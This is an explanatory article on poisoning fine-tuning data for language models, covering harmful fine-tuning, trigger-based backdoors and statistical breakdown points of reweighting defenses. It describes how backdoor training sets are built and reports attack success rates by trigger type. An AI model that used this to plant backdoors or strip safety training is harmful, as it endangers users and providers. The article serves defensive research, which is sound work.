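# Breakdown points of data-reweighting defenses against poisoned fine-tuning data

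## Fine-tuning on untrusted data and defenses that weight the examples

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job or answers in a particular manner. The examples often come from people the trainer doesn't know, and an attacker among them can plant or alter some examples to change what the model learns. This is called data poisoning. Reweighting defenses leave most of the training procedure unchanged but multiply each example's contribution by a weight, which should be small for poisoned examples. Experiments can partly answer how much poisoned data such a defense can tolerate. Statisticians have also long studied this question, and they call the smallest share of bad data that can ruin an estimate its breakdown point.

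### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, uses pairs of a prompt and the answer the trainer wants. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the input as examples of correct responses to prompts. For a sentiment classifier, the prompt might be a film review and the answer the word "positive".

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss of an example is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the wanted answer. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, write it as

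ℓ(θ; x, y) = −(1/T) Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the model's trainable parameters. If the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6.

Training lowers this number by small steps. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest, so the training program moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. It does this for a batch B of examples at a time, using the average of their gradients:

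θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) Σ_{i in B} ∇ℓ_i(θ).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most trainers use Adam or a related optimizer, which also rescales each coordinate of the step according to past gradients. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The number of epochs and the batch size vary considerably. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, train for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of ten, so each example contributes to 20 of the 2,000 steps. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use a single epoch with batches of 32. Unless the trainer adds weights, each step uses a plain average over the batch, so an example from a stranger gets the same weight as one the trainer wrote.

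Changing all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many trainers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021). LoRA freezes each original parameter matrix W₀ and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. In GPT-3, each attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA update to it has 98,304. LoRA is still the usual starting point for newer variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026), and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that it is light enough for a company that fine-tunes models for many customers at once. LoRA restricts which numbers can change, but training still averages the examples in the same way, which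 is what matters for poisoning.

### Who can plant examples

The attacker researchers have studied most is a customer of a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a dataset, and the company trains its own model on it and serves the result. OpenAI's service was the standard example, but the company is now closing it. According to its documentation, new users can no longer join, and according to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs only through January 6, 2027. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. For example, Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised fine-tuning of open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

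Huang and colleagues suggest that customers might sabotage a model they are paying for in order to frame the provider, which serves the harmful answers from its own machines and can hardly deny responsibility for them. They think it is more common for customers to collect harmful material innocently, because they don't notice it or have no means of filtering it out. A defense has to handle both cases, but only the deliberate attacker will adapt to it.

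A contractor who writes training examples for a developer is another possible source. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data this way and that an attacker could infiltrate the workforce, but they add that researchers know less about how practical this is. Poisoned examples could also come from someone who publishes a dataset. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and data, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as arguably an easier point of attack than the much larger pre-training corpus. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, treat the danger as a supply-chain problem. Their paper *Trained to betray* discusses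 how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to the remote execution of malicious code through coding agents.

An attacker who supplies a checkpoint (a saved model) has already done the training. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the victim runs the training. Reweighting examples can help only against data poisoning.

These attackers also control different amounts of the data, which matters for how much poisoning a defense must tolerate. The contamination fraction ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count m is the number of poisoned examples. A contractor or dataset author usually controls a small part of a mixture that someone else assembles. A customer controls the whole upload and can set ε to any value up to 1.

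### What the attacker wants

In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests in general. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but fine-tuning on a fairly small number of examples that answer them can undo that training. The usual measure is the harmful score, which is the share of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts that a separate moderation model classes as unsafe.

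In 2025, Hu and colleagues gave safety training to Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of them from a film-review sentiment task and the rest harmful. The harmful score was 1.3% with no harmful examples, 21.9% with 5%, 33.7% with 10%, and 61.7% with 20%. Accuracy on the sentiment task did not reveal the damage. It was 93.1% with 10% harmful examples and 81.5% with none, so someone who checked only this accuracy would have preferred the poisoned model. The damage also varied by model. With 10% harmful examples, the harmful score was 64.3% for Gemma2-9B and 25.5% for Qwen2-7B.

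A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase chosen by the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behavior. Fendley and colleagues define it as the mean score over the triggered test set, where a function scores each output between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). An attacker who wants to stay hidden also has to track how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

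Souly and colleagues built such a backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their training sets contained ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger, followed by harmful answers. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful questions without the trigger, so it would have passed a harmful-score test that used ordinary prompts. It also did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained without the poison.

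The planted behavior here was compliance with harmful requests, so harmful fine-tuning and backdoors can share a payload and differ only in the trigger. The names of the measures also overlap. Huang and colleagues found that some papers report a harmful score under the name "attack success rate", while others use GPT-4 to grade answers on a five-point scale or a program to search them for set phrases. Two papers' percentages may therefore not be comparable even when the labels match.

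The remaining aim is general degradation, in which the attacker wants the model to perform badly and does not much care how. The natural measure is clean performance, the average score on unpoisoned test inputs. Work on language models has mostly assumed instead that the attacker tries to preserve clean performance, since a drop would arouse suspicion. General degradation is the aim closest to classical robust statistics, where the adversary wants the estimate to be as wrong as possible.

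### Putting weights on the examples

A reweighting defense replaces the plain sum of losses with a weighted one:

L_w(θ) = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ), with every w_i ≥ 0.

The gradient of this sum is Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ), so an example with weight 0.1 contributes a tenth as much to the gradient as it would with weight 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant amounts to changing the learning rate, so the defense depends on the weights of poisoned examples relative to those of clean ones.

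Hard filtering is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, so training proceeds as usual on the examples with weight 1. Shen and colleagues use graded weights to build a hard filter. They learn a weight for every example, rank the examples by weight, and fine-tune only on a chosen top percentage. Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the graded weights and continue to adjust them during training.

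A defender can weight each example by its loss, on the theory that poisoned examples are harder (or suspiciously easier) to fit than clean ones. The weights can also depend on how unusual an example's gradient, or the model's internal representation of it, is among the others. A third option is to compare the examples with trusted data known to be clean, and give less weight to those that pull the model away from it.

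### How much poison remains after weighting

Suppose there are n examples, and that a poisoned example gets on average r times the weight of a clean one. The εn poisoned examples then carry a total weight proportional to εr, and the clean ones a total proportional to 1 − ε. The poisoned share of the total weight, or weighted contamination, is

εr / (εr + 1 − ε).

If 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and have weight 0.1, while the rest have weight 1, the poisoned examples have a total weight of 10 and the clean ones 900. The weighted contamination is then 10/910, or 1.1%, compared with 10% before weighting. Weighting multiplies the odds of poisoned to clean data by r, the ratio of a poisoned example's weight to a clean one's, so here the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:90.

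The same formula covers hard filters if r is the survival rate of poisoned examples divided by that of clean ones. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that let through 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones, which gives r = 0.0771/0.9636, or 0.08. Of the 1,000 examples in the case above, about 8 poisoned and 867 clean ones would survive, a contamination of 0.9%. A soft weight of 0.08 gives the same result in the formula, but its effect on training may differ, because the filter leaves a few poisoned examples at full weight while the soft weight keeps all 100 at a reduced weight.

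| Contamination fraction ε | Weighted contamination, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 81.8% | 94.7% |

The last column is for a rule that mistakenly gives poisoned examples twice the weight of clean ones. This can happen when a rule favors examples with low loss, because it will upweight any poison that is easy to learn.

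Weighted contamination measures the poisoned examples' share of the total weight, but an example's effect on the parameters depends on its weight times its gradient. A safety-trained model gives a harmful answer little probability, so the loss on such an example starts high and its gradient may well be larger than that of a film review. If it were five times as large, and if gradients within each group pointed the same way, the hundred poisoned examples at weight 0.1 would contribute 50 units of weighted gradient against 900 from the clean examples. That is 5.3% of the total, compared with 1.1% of the weight.

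Souly and colleagues found that the attack success rate of their backdoor depended mainly on m. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, although it greatly reduced ε. Weighting may still help, because a weight of 0.1 shrinks each poisoned example's contribution to a step, whereas adding clean data in a single epoch leaves each poisoned example with one full-strength contribution. But the finding does mean that we cannot predict the damage from a weighted contamination of 1.1% using an experiment in which 1.1% of the raw data was poisoned.

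The larger difficulty is that r depends on the data. If r stayed at 0.1 regardless of the amount of poison, a trainer who could tolerate a weighted contamination of 10% could tolerate an ε of up to about 53%. But most rules compute their weights at least partly from the dataset that the attacker has tampered with, and a rule that penalizes unusual examples becomes less able to pick out poisoned ones as they become more common. An attacker who knows the rule can also write examples that it will weight generously. So r may rise with ε, perhaps suddenly, and the formula alone is not enough to predict where. The question for each kind of weighting is therefore how large ε can be before no rule of that kind keeps the model acceptable.

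## Contamination models and the classical breakdown point

The damage done by a given fraction of contaminated data can vary widely, depending on what the attacker is allowed to change and what they know when they change it. Statisticians specify these conditions with a contamination model, an exact rule for how bad data enters a sample. A breakdown point is defined for one such model, so a method that tolerates 20% contamination under one model may not tolerate 20% under another.

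### What the attacker may change

The simplest model comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1964. Every example comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker likes. The attacker picks Q without seeing the sample and can't touch the clean examples. The number of bad examples is random. With 1,000 examples and ε = 10% it is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) also defines a variant in which the number of bad examples is fixed and at most εn.

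In additive contamination, the attacker adds m examples to n clean ones, so ε = m/(n + m). The attacker may read the clean examples first but can't remove any. In replacement contamination, the attacker reads the whole dataset and replaces any εn examples with anything. Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. Malicious noise lies between the two. Each example is randomly selected with probability ε, and the attacker may replace the selected examples with anything.

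Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 50 are harmful questions followed by refusals. An attacker who can replace any 5% of the data can turn all 50 refusals into harmful answers. If the attacker can only add 50 harmful answers, the refusals stay, and the dataset contains 50 of each. With malicious noise at 5%, the attacker still writes about 50 harmful answers, but on average these replace only two or three of the refusals.

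The additive model fits a contractor who adds m finished examples to a pool. Malicious noise is closer if the developer hands out prompts at random and the contractor writes the answers. Replacement fits someone who publishes an edited copy of a public dataset, because they have read all of it and can delete examples as well as add them. None of these models fits a fine-tuning customer well, because the customer also chooses the harmless examples and ε can be 1. The additive model becomes useful again if the provider mixes in its own examples, although ε may still be very high. With 100 provider examples and 1,000 uploaded ones, it can reach 91%. A customer who picked up harmful material by accident is close to Huber's mixture, since nobody designed the bad examples around the rest of the data.

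Hiding the data from the attacker helps less than one might expect. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) compared an attacker who alters up to εn examples after seeing the sample with one who must commit beforehand. The second attacker can change the underlying distribution by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They proved that any algorithm that withstands the second attacker can be made to withstand the first by collecting a larger dataset and running the algorithm on a random subsample of it. But for an algorithm that uses n examples, their guarantee requires a dataset of order n⁴. That is a trillion examples for n = 1,000, before any other factors, so the guarantee offers a fine-tuning company little practical help.

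Choosing which examples to destroy can be a much bigger advantage. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two kinds of noise for learners that must run in a reasonable (polynomial) time. If the learner has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two are equally hard. If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be as large as you like. For any factor r, there is a learning problem where an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate, while no efficient learner reaches even 51% under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. (This assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.)

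The learning problem in that proof is artificial, since it hides a secret key in the labels. Blanc and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for rules that are unaffected by adding the same input once with each label. Against such a rule, an attacker who can only add examples can cancel a clean one by adding the same input with the opposite label, and then add the example they want. This takes two examples where an editor needs one. Fine-tuning doesn't meet the condition exactly, because the gradients of a refusal and of a harmful answer to the same question rarely cancel, but a factor of two is still a reasonable first guess when comparing a contractor's share of the data with an editor's.

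### Hampel's definition and the finite-sample version

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis, and Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, published a slightly different version. It treats an estimator T as a function that turns a whole distribution of data into an estimate. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write the definition as

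ε*(T, P) = inf { ε > 0 : sup over Q with d(P, Q) < ε of D(T(P), T(Q)) = ∞ }.

Here d measures the distance between two data distributions, and D measures the distance between two estimates. The breakdown point is the smallest d at which some contaminated distribution Q can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. For d, Hampel used the Prokhorov distance, which allows for large errors in a few examples and small errors, such as rounding, in all of them.

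In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for a finite sample x of n values, which uses replacement:

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { k : sup over y of D(T(x), T(y)) = ∞ },

where y runs over all samples that differ from x in at most k places. There is an additive version as well, in which the attacker adds points to a clean sample and the breakdown point is the smallest value of m/(n + m) that ruins the estimate.

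Some sources define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted examples an estimator can withstand, rather than the smallest share that makes it fail (Loh, 2023, lecture slides *Robust statistics*; MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators*, 2003). The two definitions always differ by one example, so the mean has a breakdown point of 0 under the first and 1/n under the second.

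The ten numbers 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 5. Their median, the midpoint of the two middle values, is also 5, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values. An attacker then replaces the lowest k numbers with 1,000, which stands for a value as large as they like.

| Numbers replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
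| 1 | 104.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 204.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 304.1 | 172 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 403.7 | 337.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 503.2 | 503.5 | 504 |

One bad number among ten can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/10, or 1/n for n numbers. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values can tolerate two bad numbers, because it drops both if they are extreme, but not three. Its breakdown point is 3/10, or (j + 1)/n if it drops j values from each end. The median breaks down only when half the numbers are bad.

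Trimming is a form of hard filtering, but soft weights can match the median's breakdown point of 1/2. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, studied estimators that choose T to minimize a sum Σ ρ(x_i − T). Such an estimator can be written as a weighted mean, where a number at distance r from T gets the weight ρ′(r)/r. If ρ is symmetric and its slope ρ′ is bounded and never decreases, the breakdown point is 1/2. A number's pull on the estimate is its weight times its distance, and a bounded slope limits this pull because the weight of a distant number falls at least as fast as 1/r. If ρ itself is bounded, the pull of very distant numbers fades to zero, but the breakdown point is typically slightly lower than 1/2. So graded weights needn't reach zero to withstand a large minority of bad data, at least when estimating a single number.

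### What happens below the breakdown point

The median in the table moved from 5 to 7.5 before it broke down. The breakdown point doesn't measure this drift, and Loh calls it a very rough notion for a similar reason. Two other quantities describe how an estimator behaves under less contamination.

The influence function gives the effect of a tiny share of bad data placed at a chosen value, divided by that share. This effect grows without limit for the mean as the value moves away, but is at most about 1.25σ for the median of normally distributed data with standard deviation σ. Hampel (2005), *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, describes the influence function as a linear approximation near the clean distribution and the breakdown point as the distance to the nearest point where the estimator goes to infinity. The breakdown point therefore indicates roughly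 how far the approximation can be trusted. Hampel's rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

For the median, we can calculate the other quantity, the worst-case error at a given ε. In a large normal sample, the worst attack under Huber's mixture puts all the bad data far out on one side. This shifts the median by t standard deviations, where Φ(t) = 1/(2(1 − ε)) and Φ is the normal distribution function. At ε = 12.5%, a quarter of the breakdown point, the shift is 0.18σ and the linear approximation gives 0.16σ. At 25%, they are 0.43σ and 0.31σ, so Hampel's rule slightly overstates the range where the approximation is accurate. The median has still not broken down at 49%, where the shift is 2.1σ, but a user who needs an error below 0.2σ can tolerate only about 14% contamination.

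A finite sample also adds sampling error. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error is of order σ²(1/n + ε²) for ε below 1/5, and no estimator achieves a better order. With 1,000 examples, the two terms are equal when ε is about 3%. The attacker adds little to the sampling error below roughly that level and causes most of the total error above it.

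Two estimators with high breakdown points may also differ in accuracy. For vector data, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a high breakdown point. But *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) points out that this estimator does not achieve the optimal error rate under contamination, while another generalization of the median, due to John Tukey, does.

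### Where the ceiling of one half comes from

Nothing in the table lasted beyond half, and for a large family of rules nothing can. Davies and Gather illustrate this with six numbers:

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ,

where λ is very large. Perhaps the three low numbers are clean and an attacker moved the others up by λ. Perhaps the high ones are clean and the attacker moved three down. The dataset is the same in both cases, and a rule that treats the numbers symmetrically returns the same estimate. In one of the two cases that estimate is wrong by about λ/2 or more, and λ has no limit.

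The argument has four premises. The attacker controls half the examples and can set them to anything, including a shifted copy of the clean data. The rule uses only the dataset, so the argument does not cover defenses that also have trusted data. Failure is defined as unbounded error. Finally, the rule works equally well wherever the clean data lies.

Statisticians call this last property translation equivariance. It means that adding a constant a to every number moves the estimate by a, so T(x + a) = T(x) + a. The mean and the median both have it. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a short proof that any rule with this property breaks down once an attacker can replace ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of the n numbers. Suppose the attacker adds λ to half of a clean sample x, producing y. Subtracting λ from every number in y restores the shifted half and changes the other half, so an attacker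 could also have made y − λ from x by changing half of it. Equivariance forces T(y) and T(y − λ) to differ by exactly λ. If λ is large, they can't both be near T(x), so at least one of the two attacks succeeds.

The 2005 theorem also applies to other symmetries. If a rule is equivariant under a group of transformations, its breakdown point is at most (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the clean data that a transformation in the group leaves fixed, counting only transformations that would move any estimate arbitrarily far if repeated. A shift moves every point, so for shifts Δ is 0 and the bound is 1/2. Rules that must also be equivariant under rotation and stretching can have a lower bound, such as 1/3 when the clean data are three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

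The upper bound on the breakdown point doesn't apply to estimators that aren't equivariant. If we know that the true value lies between 0 and 10, we can clip every estimate to that range, so no amount of bad data can send it to infinity and the breakdown point is 1. Davies and Gather construct a slope estimator that clips its answer to between −n and n, where n is the sample size. It also has breakdown point 1, and on clean data it converges to the true slope. Hampel objected that this plays with asymptotics, and it's hard to disagree. With 1,000 examples and a true slope of 1, an attacker could still push the estimate to 1,000, because a breakdown point of 1 guarantees only that the estimate is finite here.

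The symmetry between the two halves is also fragile. If 1.5 + λ in the six numbers becomes 1.51 + λ, the high group is no longer an exact copy of the low group, and Davies and Gather note that one can define an equivariant rule that does not break down. Hampel replied that such a rule probably has a breakdown point of about 0.005 if small errors also count, as they do under the Prokhorov distance. Moving 1.5 and 1.51 + λ by 0.005 each would restore the symmetry. But Davies and Gather also give a more plausible case, where a few points lie very close to a straight line and the other 99% of the data is noise. A rule may well find the line. A rule fails at one half because the attacker's examples could themselves be a clean dataset, and it may tolerate much larger amounts of bad data that doesn't have this property.

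Fine-tuning is not obviously equivariant in the sense the theorem requires. It starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, so swapping refusals and harmful answers throughout the dataset wouldn't simply swap the results. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself cap the breakdown point of reweighting defenses at 50%.

### Clean distributions that an attacker can make identical

The even mixture is the extreme case of a more general limit, which also applies to an attacker with much less than half the data. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are two possible clean distributions, and their total variation distance is ε/(1 − ε). We can split them as

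P₁ = common part + ε/(1 − ε) · A
P₂ = common part + ε/(1 − ε) · B,

where A is what is special to P₁ and B what is special to P₂. If the truth is P₁, the attacker contributes B as the contamination. If it is P₂, the attacker contributes A. Either way the trainer receives

(1 − ε) · common part + εA + εB.

No rule can tell the two cases apart, however many examples it has. If the distance is smaller than ε/(1 − ε), the attacker needs only part of their budget. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* derives a general lower bound from this, showing that the unavoidable error is at least of the same order as the largest difference between the correct answers for two clean distributions this close together. The threshold ε/(1 − ε) is 11.1% at ε = 10% and 25% at ε = 20%. At ε = 50% it reaches 100%, so any two distributions can be confused, as with the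 even mixture.

For normal data, the median's worst-case error equals this limit at every ε below one half, so no other weighting of the examples could improve on its worst case. At ε = 10%, for example, contamination can make two normal distributions with the same σ indistinguishable if their centers are up to 0.28σ apart. Every rule must therefore risk an error of at least 0.14σ, which is also the worst-case shift of the median.

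The dataset with 50 refusals fits the same pattern. Suppose one trainer wants harmful questions refused and another wants them answered (perhaps to build a test model), and such questions make up 5% of both clean datasets. The two distributions are 5% apart, so an attacker needs ε = 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, to make them identical, which corresponds to adding the 50 harmful answers to 1,000 clean examples. The trainer knows which behavior they wanted, but a rule that uses only the dataset cannot determine it.

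### When the error cannot be infinite

A classifier can't be infinitely wrong, since its error rate is at most 100%. The useful question is then how much contamination is compatible with a chosen error rate η. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, answered it for malicious noise. A learner that must work for any distribution of inputs can guarantee an error below η only if

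ε < η/(1 + η).

To achieve an error of 1%, a learner needs a malicious rate below about 0.99%, and for an error of 10%, a rate below 9.1%. This limit holds regardless of computing power, the number of examples or the kind of model, as long as the learner's class of candidate rules meets a very weak condition.

The proof again constructs two cases that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two candidate rules, R and S, disagree about the inputs u and w. R labels u positive and w negative, and S does the opposite. If R is correct, let u make up a share η of the clean positive examples, with the rest being inputs that both rules label positive. Whenever the attacker supplies a positive example, it is w. If S is correct, w has the share η and the attacker supplies u. The learner then receives u as a positive example with probability (1 − ε)η in the first case and ε in the second, and the reverse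 for w. These probabilities are equal when ε = η/(1 + η). The attacker does the same with the negative examples, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of at least η. An attacker with a higher rate can achieve the same result by behaving honestly some of the time.

This limit is close to what a learner can achieve. Kearns and Li also show that, given enough data and unlimited computation, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples gives an error below η when ε is less than η/4. For a 1% error, a malicious rate of 0.25% is therefore tolerable in principle, but 0.99% is not. Between those rates, the learner may need a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that at a distance g below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of η/g² + d/g examples, where d measures how rich the class of candidate rules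 is. With η = 1% and g = 0.1%, the first term alone is 10,000.

The limit is so low because the attacker can choose where to place false examples. When labels flip purely at random, learners can tolerate rates close to 50% for many classes of rules. A malicious attacker does better by concentrating false examples in the small region where R and S differ, since a few are enough to match the true ones there.

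For a bounded loss, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* replaces the infinity in the classical definition with a stated limit δ. The δ-breakdown point is the smallest ε at which some attack moves the estimate by more than δ with more than a small fixed probability. Such a limit can lower the breakdown point from 50% to about 1%, as it does for a classifier that must stay below 1% error. Davies and Gather were wary of replacing infinity with a large number, because the definition loses its simplicity and the answer depends on the number chosen, but bounded errors make that choice unavoidable.

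## What counts as breakdown in a fine-tuned language model

By the classical definition, no amount of poisoned data can break a fine-tuned language model. The definition requires an attacker to be able to push the result arbitrarily far from its clean value, but fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and takes a fixed number of steps of limited length. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, and one pass in batches of four took 1,500 steps. They shortened any gradient longer than 1, and their optimizer, a variant of Adam, limits each parameter's change per step to a small multiple of the learning rate.

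The scores are bounded too, so, as with a classifier's error rate, a usable definition has to state how bad is too bad.

### Breakdown without infinity

In statistics, an estimator can break down without going to infinity. Genton and Lucas (2003), in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, proposed a definition that covers such cases. Their standard example is a series in which each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. A single enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of θ to zero. Zero is in the middle of the permitted range, but the estimate is useless because it no longer depends on the clean data.

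In a 2005 comment on Davies and Gather's paper, Genton and Lucas counted an estimator as broken once it conveys no useful information about the uncontaminated data. They compare two sets of values that the estimator can take as the clean sample varies, one without outliers and one with k outliers. The estimator has broken down if outliers can shrink the overlap between these sets to measure zero, for example to a single point. The slope estimator that Davies and Gather clipped to between −n and n breaks down with one outlier, because as the outlier grows, the estimate moves to one of those limits for every clean sample.

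Some poisoned language models fail in this way. If a backdoor makes a model refuse every request that contains the trigger, we can't learn anything from those refusals about what the clean examples taught. Harmful fine-tuning is different. The Llama2 model that Hu and colleagues poisoned became unsafe but still classified film reviews well, so its output still contained plenty of information about the clean data. Another comment on Davies and Gather's paper describes the breakdown point as the smallest contamination that could make an estimator "totally uninformative or unusable", and "unusable" describes this model better.

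Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, objected that Genton and Lucas's definition leaves out how far the estimate moves. Suppose the law forces German insurers to assume that every man lives to 75. That estimate ignores the data, so its breakdown point under the definition would be 0, but the insurers could tolerate the error. An assumed age of 65 would ruin them because it is much further from the truth. They also showed that the definition is easy to exploit. Adding a tiny sine function of the data to the clipped slope estimator raises its breakdown point from 1/n to 1 but hardly improves the estimator.

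For a bounded scale, Davies and Gather suggested naming the values that count as breakdown and then stretching the scale so that these values lie infinitely far away. If D* is the ordinary distance and θ₀ the value to avoid, the stretched distance is

D(θ₁, θ₂) = |1/D*(θ₁, θ₀) − 1/D*(θ₂, θ₀)|,

which goes to infinity as θ₂ approaches θ₀. This rescues the classical definition, but it's awkward for a language model. If θ₀ is an attack success rate of 100%, a model that obeys the trigger 96% of the time has not broken down.

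A limit below 100% is more practical, and Genton and Lucas's own discussion points toward one. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't work for a single fixed clean sample, and that anyone who fixes the sample must be explicit about the region where the estimator counts as broken. A trainer is in exactly this position, with one clean dataset and one training recipe. For a behavior b with a score between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, we can define the breakdown count as

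m*(b, τ) = min { m : s_b(A(C, z)) > τ for some allowed attack z with m poisoned examples }.

Here C is the clean set of n examples, and A is the recipe, which includes the starting model, the learning rate, the number of epochs and any weights on the examples. The trainer chooses the limit τ in advance. If the attacker adds examples, the breakdown fraction is m*/(n + m*). Scores vary between runs because the order of the examples is random, so s_b should be a typical value, such as the median over several runs.

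An experiment with one attack can only give an upper bound on m*. If 90 poisoned examples push the score past τ, then m* is at most 90 for that recipe. If they don't, a better attack with 90 examples still might. The thresholds in the experiments below therefore apply only to the attacks tested, and the true breakdown counts may be lower.

### One model, several breakdown points

The breakdown point depends heavily on the behavior and the limit. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, measured this on undefended models while developing a defense. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset. They poisoned 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples so that a trigger would make the model answer abusively, and they tried four kinds of trigger. These are the attack success rates:

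| Trigger | 10% (5,200 examples) | 20% (10,400) | 30% (15,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 12.8% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Writing style | 11.5% | 60.6% | 69.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 64.2% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| Sentence structure | 69.7% | 87.6% | 87.2% |

With a limit of 50%, the bottom two triggers break the model at 10% contamination or less. The writing style breaks it between 10% and 20%, and the rare token doesn't break it within the tested range. With a limit of 40%, the rare token also breaks it between 10% and 20%.

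A trainer might care more about accuracy on untriggered instructions. The model answered 90.4% of these correctly after clean training, while the four models trained with 30% poison answered between 61.5% and 73.9% correctly. If the trainer requires at least 75%, all four have broken down, including the one whose rare-token backdoor fails more than half the time.

The planted behavior also matters. Kim and Lee also taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B either to answer abusively or to refuse, with 20% of the data poisoned in each case. With sentence structure as the trigger, refusal succeeded 72.5% of the time and abuse 43.6%. With writing style as the trigger, refusal succeeded 12.4% of the time and abuse 94.0%. Which behavior was easier to plant depended on the trigger, so a breakdown point measured for one behavior is of little use in predicting the other's.

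Ouyang and colleagues found a similar separation without any trigger. They mixed correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law, then tested the model's competence in the same domain and its moral alignment on unrelated questions. Competence fell steeply once more than half the answers were wrong. In finance, health and law, alignment changed noticeably only when more than 75% were wrong, and incorrect answers about code did not affect it at any ratio they tried.

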